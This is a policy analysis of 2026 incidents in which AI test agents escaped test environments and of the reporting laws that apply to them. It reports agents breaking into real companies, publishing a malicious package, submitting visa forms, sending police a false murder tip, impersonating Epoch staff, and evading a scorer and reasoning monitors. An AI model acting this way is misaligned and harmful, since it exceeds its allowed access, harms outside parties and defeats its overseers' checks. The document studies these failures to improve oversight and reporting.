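- set triggers for escalating a concern, according to its severity;
- make sure that alerts and employees' observations reach the right people;
- specify which teams must take part in the response;
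- settle who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

These plans fit the earlier failures well. With a working escalation rule, the May sighting might have reached the security leaders, and someone with clear authority over restarts might have asked harder questions on 7 July. OpenAI lists the protocol under "Changes made", but it describes the triggers as still in development and most of the rest in the future tense. The outside reviewers did not assess the remedies, so the evidence for this part of the plan is OpenAI's own description.

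OpenAI has been more specific about alerts. Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and page staff at any hour about the most serious behaviour. OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that agents were misusing the server but let them continue. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have expected them to pause the run if it ranked the alert as severe enough.

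This is a sensible change, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a break-in. It will work less well if nearly all the alerts are false, because tired responders could start routinely dismissing them before the time limit. OpenAI could show how the rule works in practice by publishing how many alerts it gets, how many lead to a pause, and how often a dismissed alert later proves real.

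OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. They probably would have caught something, because the agents were remarkably frank in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods by studying this incident. If the current monitors include those improvements, testing them on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. An alert also might not have prevented the breach, since the one on 27 June came two weeks beforehand and didn't help. A more convincing test would plant an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour in a training run and see whether anyone stops it.

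### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI's dealings with METR became part of a dispute over the firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) traces the story to a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October, which said that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

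OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the researchers had shared.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

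OpenAI has good reasons to restrict what its staff share. An outside investigator may need to see raw transcripts, but not the company's training secrets or a list of unfixed security flaws. If employees, including safety researchers, could breach confidentiality whenever they thought something was important, OpenAI might stop inviting investigators.

The researchers also have a good argument, because outside reviews depend on employees speaking frankly. Wijk and colleagues thanked the OpenAI staff who did. If staff think a misjudged message to an invited investigator could get them fired, they will say less next time. The three researchers warned that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak, though this is hard to verify because frightened employees are unlikely to say so.

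OpenAI's statement addresses only the question of procedure, and the public cannot check its answer. Korbak may have broken a clear rule, or a vague one that nobody had adapted for staff whose job was to help investigators. OpenAI could narrow the dispute by publishing the policy and describing the type of information involved, without revealing the information itself. Saying whether it had approved similar disclosures by other employees would also help.

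## Test agents that acted on live systems

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All three involved tests by Irregular, a security firm that AI companies hire to assess how dangerous a model is before release. OpenAI and Meta also confirmed break-ins during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

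### A fictional company with a real web address

In one of these tests, a model had to help a malicious employee get into the main database of a medium-sized company. Irregular had invented the company, but its name matched a real web domain. The model's instructions included the target's name and its addresses on Irregular's private network. Anthropic also told its models that they had no internet access, which was false. In most runs, models attacked the invented company as intended, but in a few they went online and broke into the real one. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.

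Irregular's postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, attributes the name match to "human oversight". It adds that the real domain "was not widely known" and that an initial review had missed it. One lesson it lists is that new domains appear constantly, so an invented name can come to match a real one after engineers have built the test.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said these explanations "imply a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and a timing artifact respectively". He argues in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that only one can be the operative cause and that Irregular does not identify it. Each explanation leads to a different verdict on Irregular's procedure.

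| Explanation | Did staff follow the procedure? | Was the procedure adequate? | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone checked the name carelessly or not at all | No | Possibly | Make sure someone does the check properly |
| Staff checked, but the domain was too obscure to find | Yes | Only if no reasonable check would have found it | Use a better check, if there is one |
| Someone registered the domain after the check | Yes | Not if the test stayed in use without another check | Check again before each run |

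The claim about obscurity is weaker than it sounds, because anyone can look up whether an exact domain is registered, however few people visit it. A web search can easily miss a little-known company, so if Irregular relied on one, its check was inadequate and the limitation was avoidable.

Woodward slightly overstates the conflict, since a careless reviewer could also have missed an obscure domain. Only the timing explanation conflicts with the others, because nobody can overlook a domain that doesn't exist yet. Irregular said its initial review missed the connection, which suggests that the domain already existed, and its point about new domains may have been only general advice. If so, its plan to recheck names before each run may not help much, because repeating a poor check would probably miss the same domain again. Irregular could show whether the domain already existed, without naming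 the company, by publishing when its engineers chose the name and when someone registered the domain.

### Causes beyond the name

A better name check would not have prevented Anthropic's other two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. In the other, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The common factor in the incidents was the models' connection to the internet.

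The companies also describe that connection differently. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. OpenAI also uses "misconfiguration" in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Irregular wrote that the access was unintentional, but argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access.

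If someone chose the wrong setting, the rule about internet access may have been fine. If the two companies had different ideas about what the setting should be, they lacked an adequate procedure for agreeing on it. Either way, somebody could have tested the connection before the models started, which Anthropic acknowledged would have helped. Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Cutting off access works whichever explanation is right, though it makes the tests less realistic.

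The models' own behaviour is another possible cause. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had kept saying they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

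Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless. It also admitted that its claims about the models' beliefs, based on what they said, had been too strong. These findings raise the question of whether Anthropic's own training and pre-release checks were adequate, as well as Irregular's network settings. The checks had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

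Irregular wrote that the name-match incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model. That may be fair as a judgment of hacking ability, since the target was poorly secured, but it is less convincing for behaviour, because Anthropic found in its investigation that its models differed in how they responded to signs that a target was real.

### How many incidents, and who suffered them

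Irregular says it has "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached". Its customers are AI companies, and the organisations that the models broke into were not among them. Woodward thought the statement was probably true but potentially misleading because of where it appeared. The statement covers the outcome for customers, who were never in much danger. Irregular also says it made sure the affected parties were notified, but doesn't say when or how many there were.

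The firm also gives no total number of incidents. It calls the cases its customers disclosed "not materially separate" because they came from the same underlying issue. Woodward replied that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Grouping them makes sense for an engineer looking for the fault, but a company whose database an AI model has entered has little reason to care whether the same fault affected another company.

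Irregular puts the rate of break-ins at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's original count of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, is consistent with that. But each model is tested in thousands of simulations, so a break-in will eventually happen even at a very low rate.

Anthropic's count was incomplete as well. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company on 2 September, complaining that it had not said whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar (2026) also asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic had found some that its original search had missed, and in them a fourth incident, from January, that had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned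 roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The later investigation also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the real company. The July account mentions stolen credentials and database access, but no deletions. Anthropic published it within a week of finding the incidents, so some omissions were likely, but readers had no way of knowing that it left out part of the damage.

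The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident and reported it in more detail. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. Agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The Record notes that AISI's technical report named the models, gave the number of incidents and the times of detection, and committed AISI to an independent review. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the causes were different, but its report shows that a testing organisation can publish these basic facts.

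### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published another disclosure, "Investigating unintended model actions". In one test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there.

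The models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* dates one to May and the other 19 to August. The government had not processed any of them, and the State Department said the models had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

The models left their practice environment and used a live government service without permission, which closely resembles what US agencies now call a control incident. Reviewers who considered only damage might have found little to discuss, since nobody seems to have been harmed. The application in May was also a warning. If Anthropic had noticed it and fixed the test, the 19 applications in August might never have happened.

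Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", on a website for public tips, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police learned of the deception almost three months later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submitted the tip |
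| Late September | Anthropic detected it |
| 7 October | Anthropic notified the police |
| 9 October | The police made the incident public |

The exact date of the tip comes from Mitchell's (2026) *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, which credits a local television station. The date of notification comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

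The police criticised what they described as a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. By these dates, the delay was 81 days. Anthropic did not know about the tip for about ten weeks of that time, and then took 1 to 2.5 weeks to tell the police.

These two delays call for different remedies. Anthropic could shorten the wait after detection by setting a deadline for contacting affected parties, although it would need some time to confirm what had happened. To shorten the ten weeks before detection, it would need to monitor its tests more closely. If Anthropic had a rule to notify affected parties within three weeks of detecting an incident, it could truthfully have said that it followed the rule here, but the police would still have had a false tip in their system for 81 days. A deadline that starts at detection also gives a company little reason to look harder for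 incidents.

Mitchell reports, citing another outlet, that the tip did not seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic's transcripts could show what the model wrote and when it submitted the form, but only the police would know whether a detective had spent an afternoon on the tip or contacted the victim's family. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning about the tip.

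### Two reports on the agents that attacked Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents went looking for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes AI benchmarks. Both organisations published reports on the incident on the same day in November. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both reports.

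The agents looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to attack its database and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a local copy of the website. They worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back twice. The redirection was a reasonable idea, but it left the agents with a reason and a way to return. OpenAI had made much the same mistake when it rebuilt its compromised server and resumed testing.

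In its report, Trajectory Labs describes its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch could hardly have discovered that gap from its own records. The admission is useful because it points to a specific remedy, which is to have someone else take over the monitoring when the usual person is away.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October and reports that the agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. Epoch was well placed to judge this because it knows what its servers hold and which parts are private. An operator of such agents can see that an attack appeared to fail, but may not know what else the agents reached.

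Epoch also proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI agents: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Asking for Epoch's consent would have been practical, because a company that sends agents to look for answers to Epoch's benchmarks can foresee that they might visit Epoch's website. A consent requirement would not have helped the Philadelphia police or the company whose name Irregular accidentally used, because nobody had planned for the agents to contact them.

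Active monitoring addresses those accidents better. It could have shortened the ten weeks before Anthropic noticed the false tip, and might have stopped Trajectory Labs' agents before they returned a second time. But a company could obtain consent and assign someone to watch the agents, and still let them do damage. Full reporting is the standard most likely to reveal that damage, if the report includes what happened to the people affected.

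### What an affected party's account adds

An operator's records can be misleading even when complete. Anthropic tested whether new automated monitors that read its models' reasoning would have caught the earlier break-ins. The monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. The affected company's records would not have depended on the model's reasoning.

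Affected parties sometimes discover activity that no one told them about, as Hugging Face did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later investigated and found that OpenAI's agents had been active on its sites and had edited some of its wikis, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

But the affected organisation may not have noticed anything. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account, the company had reached two. Neither had noticed the break-in, and Anthropic had to tell them what to look for. An affected organisation also rarely knows why an agent acted as it did or how many similar runs ended harmlessly, so its account can't replace the operator's.

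Affected parties have their own interests too. A website's owner may want to reassure users that their data is safe, and an organisation that has just been attacked may describe the attack in the worst possible terms. Comparing the two accounts helps most where they disagree, or where one side admits something that makes it look bad.

Neely argues that Trajectory Labs and Epoch were each more open because they were certain the other would publish. That is plausible, but two reports cannot establish it, and Trajectory Labs might have been just as open without that pressure. Neely concedes that the evidence is thin and that both organisations had reputational reasons to publish their reports.

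The sample is also self-selected. Epoch studies AI, has the expertise to analyse an attack by agents, and has an interest in better testing standards. A small business that lost records in a similar attack might not know what had happened, or might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. The affected parties that publish reports may therefore be the ones best able to cope with an incident, and their reports would then make the harm look milder than it usually is. Companies that run agents could partly correct for this by asking every organisation whose systems their agents reach to write a short statement of what it found, and publishing the statement alongside their own review, anonymously if necessary.

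## What reporting rules ask developers to show

Most of what outsiders know about break-ins by test agents comes from companies that chose to publish it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two slow disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

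California and the European Union now require companies to report some AI incidents, and New York will from January 2027. All three set a high threshold for reporting, and the two state laws require almost no explanation of why an incident happened. Voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 sets a much lower threshold.

### Who has to report, and when

| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
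|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similar models | Much the same, but a reasonable belief is enough | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
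| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it, including OpenAI | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | None of its own | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
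| US agencies' guidance | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | A control incident, with some practices also covering near-misses | No binding deadline | None | Voluntary, published in October 2026 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or bodily injury;
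- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified, because it killed eight people and OpenAI had not lost control of ChatGPT. The law does not cover a school's gun detector.

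New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". She signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments kept the shorter deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The penalties in the table come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which was published before the amendments.

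According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, but New York also requires one when the developer reasonably believes one has. The difference matters when a company is still working out what happened. OpenAI apologised for finishing its internal investigation of the Medicare breach before telling Australia anything.

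Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the beginning of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

### What a report has to contain

| Rule | Was the procedure followed? | Was it adequate? | What harm resulted? | Did the fix work? | Who examines the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Only a short description of the incident | Not required | California's Office of Emergency Services |
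| RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Only a short description of the incident | Not required, though the regulator may add follow-up reports | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | Not specified | Relevant information about the incident | Possible corrective measures, but not their results | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Partly, through any failure of safeguards | Yes, through a root-cause analysis | The harm and who suffered it | Measures taken or planned, but not their results | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
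| US agencies' guidance | Partly, through outside audits | Yes, through analysis of evidence and of weak controls | Through coordination with affected parties | Yes, before agents resume work | The organisation itself, with outside auditors |

A New York report must contain four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four. If the Hugging Face incident had qualified, OpenAI could have met this requirement in half a page, without mentioning the responders who let the test continue on 27 June or the training that had rewarded cheating.

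A short form is reasonable for a first alert, since a developer may know little after 72 hours. But neither state law requires a fuller account later. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the RAISE Act, New York's new office can add post-incident follow-ups. If the office required developers to measure how often a fault recurred after the fix, it would learn more than by asking only whether the fix is in place.

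Signatories to the EU code must report much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the people affected and a root-cause analysis. The analysis must cover the model's outputs, what contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. These requirements cover all three questions reviewers can ask, but developers don't have to show that their remedy worked.

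Very little of what developers report reaches the public directly. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for California's reporting portal, invites confidential reports from the public as well as developers, so a company attacked by an agent could file one. According to CounselStack's copy of SB 53, officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety and security when they do.

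California's emergency office must also report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, starting 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Fischer and Presta find that no breakout has clearly met the law's definition, so the first report may be short. New York will publish an anonymised yearly report from 2028.

### Holding a developer to its own framework

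SB 53 regulates procedure through a separate duty. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then comply with it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for this document. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

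The attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. The law therefore makes a company's internal procedure a legal standard, but largely lets the company decide how demanding that standard is. Boeing, by contrast, had to meet requirements written by a regulator.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to pause any test within 30 minutes of a severe alert, while another promises to "respond to alerts appropriately". Both then let a test run for two hours after such an alert. The first developer has broken its framework and could face a penalty. The second probably hasn't, although it behaved the same way and had the worse procedure. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the vague promise.

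California limits this problem by requiring a large developer to cover a list of topics in its framework, including how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A company could still write a weak framework and follow it, but it would have to publish the framework, and critics could compare it with those of competitors.

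There is a decent argument for letting developers write the first draft of their procedures. They know their models better than legislators do. The technology also changes quickly, and a fixed standard can become outdated, as the FAA's assumption about pilots' reaction times did. These are reasons to keep the procedures flexible, but not to exempt them from approval by someone outside the company.

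### What counts as a control incident

Under the federal guidance, an event counts as a control incident if an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if no harm follows. NIST, NSA and CISA define "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If a criminal hides commands on a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies would not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

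The agencies also separate control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's database causes both. An agent may cause only a control incident if it makes an unauthorised payment, moves a machine without permission or contacts an outsider, as in Anthropic's false murder tip.

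The Irregular test in which an invented company shared a real one's name is a harder case, because Anthropic could argue that the model attacked the company it was told to attack. But the instructions also gave addresses on a private network, which suggests that the task covered only the invented company. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", so a mistake by the people who set up a test would not by itself exclude the incident.

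The agencies want companies to score the severity of control incidents and near-misses (events that could foreseeably have become control incidents), but say severity scores need more work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could report very different scores for the same event.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists ten practices, the seventh of which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that executives should learn about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This advice is closely relevant to OpenAI's restart on 7 July, because agents were online again within hours.

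The guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore all of it. It also can't help with incidents that nobody notices. Johnson reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. METR's president told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their test agents. The agencies recommend testing such controls with humans as well as AI before using them.

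### How the rules apply to the Hugging Face incident

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Their conclusion fits the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the agents are not known to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

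The provision on deception comes closer to applying, because it doesn't require an injury. The agents had used a hidden message board and tried to work out how to fool the scorer, during a test of hacking, not deception. Whether the provision applies therefore probably depends on whether this "materially increased catastrophic risk". Officials could reasonably have concluded that a break-in at one company, with only minor disguises in the transcripts, didn't show this. They could also have given more weight to the fact that about 700 agents joined an attack without OpenAI's knowledge.

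California's interpretation could matter beyond this case. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. New York has already adopted much the same definition. Its law was not in force in July but would probably have produced the same result.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill defined a safety incident as one that increased the risk of critical harm, for instance through a model acting without a user's request. It might have covered the attack, although someone would still have had to show that the risk had increased.

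OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said it wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

OpenAI did notify the EU, but it isn't clear that it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers an AI malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

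- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably did none of these. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The agents took private data, and if that included Europeans' personal information, the attack could fall under the third heading, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

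The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice give a stronger reason to report than the Act's definition does. The guidelines, which are not binding, count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches and explicitly includes cyberattacks. An attack on another company's servers easily fits this wording, but to count under California's law it must also hurt someone or show a catastrophic risk.

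It is also unclear whether the Act covers escapes from internal tests, like that of OpenAI's agents, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. It would be odd for a law on serious incidents to leave out the riskiest tests, but the exclusion is meant to spare regulators from supervising every laboratory experiment.

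The AI Office sent its first formal requests to AI companies on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, reports that the office sent requests about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. These questions concern whether the companies' procedures were adequate. The outside reviewers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards.

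OpenAI has also reported an event even further from the Act's threshold, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with chatter. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the code makes such reports easier because signatories recognise that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A Commission spokesperson said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they would take.

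The deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its role the next day. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. It mattered more whether the incident had to be reported at all, and what OpenAI would have had to explain if it did.

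The attack clearly counts under the US agencies' definition. OpenAI instructed the agents to use one intended method, but they broke out of the test, bypassed its limits and entered another company's systems.

### GovAI's proposed changes

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research group on AI policy, uses this incident to argue for stronger rules. It has seven recommendations, including a trial of legal safe harbours to encourage early reporting. The other six would change what companies report, who investigates and what happens afterwards:

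- Companies would have to report near misses.
- Reporting duties would cover training, testing and internal use of models.
- Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation.
- Investigators would have more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it.
- The rules would specify what data developers must preserve.
- Developers would have to plan fixes and share lessons with the industry, and someone would check that they had made the changes.

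A near-miss rule would have been most useful to OpenAI before July. Someone there would have had to decide whether the May sighting and the scanning on 27 June qualified, and might have asked why the agents were behaving that way. The failed attempt to break into the package server on 8 May would still have gone unreported, because nobody seems to have noticed it.

Waymo's record in Austin also shows why reporting rules need a trigger besides harm. Its cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 26 times without hitting anyone, so a rule that required reports only after an injury would have covered none of these events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, though it notes that there was no agreed definition of "incident" in July 2025.

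Independent investigations would address the largest gap in the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack. An investigator with legal powers could have asked who approved the restart and what that person knew. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting.

Finding suitable investigators would be difficult. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that AI companies rely on small nonprofits such as METR when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know how to reconstruct a break-in, but they may have less experience working out why an AI model behaved as it did. A serious investigation would probably need both kinds of expertise, and someone who can interview managers.

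GovAI's recommendation on follow-up improves on the state laws, but it would only require someone to make sure that promised changes happen, not that they work. Waymo's November fix would have met that requirement, even though its cars kept passing stopped buses afterward.

### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, sets out some of the industry's concerns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It wants precise definitions and deadlines that allow thorough analysis. It also warns against rules under which sharing information accidentally creates a duty to report. If an engineer's warning to a rival company could trigger a reporting deadline, her own company's lawyers might tell her not to send it.

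Reporting rules can address the concern about deadlines fairly simply by separating the first alert from the analysis, as the EU code already does. OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare portal shows what can happen when a company waits for a complete account.

Too many reports would be a more serious problem. Suppose companies send a regulator 2,000 near-miss reports a year, and an official spends three hours on each. That takes 6,000 hours, or about four full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year. Investigating every report for 500 hours would take 1 million hours, or 625 staff. Fully investigating only the most serious 1%, or 20 cases, would take 10,000 hours, or about six more staff. Near-miss reporting is therefore practical if most reports are short and the regulator can choose which ones to pursue.

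The choice would still be hard, because an event may look trivial until someone compares it with others. OpenAI's responders treated the scanning on 27 June as part of a hacking test, and a busy official might have done the same. Standard forms would help officials notice the same behaviour at several companies, which no company could do from its own records.

Investigations also cost developers money. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a small developer might not be able to, and SB 53 requires even frontier developers that are too small to have to publish a framework to report incidents. GovAI would limit independent investigations to sufficiently serious events, which should keep the burden reasonable if regulators define "serious" well.

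Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed report may describe an unfixed security flaw or reveal how a company trains its models. A developer can give this material to a regulator without publishing it, and both state laws make some allowance for sensitive information. But the same protection could hide embarrassing management decisions. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring a public summary of what happened, who suffered harm, which safeguard failed and whether the fix worked. Little of that would help an attacker once the company had fixed the flaw.

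The Forum also warns that a duty to report cannot replace the ability to respond. That is a fair criticism of any reporting law, because even a regulator that received a perfect report on 8 July would still have needed someone at OpenAI to stop the agents.

### The White House commitments

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia also made commitments to the federal government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

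*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under deadlines the White House set on 3 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

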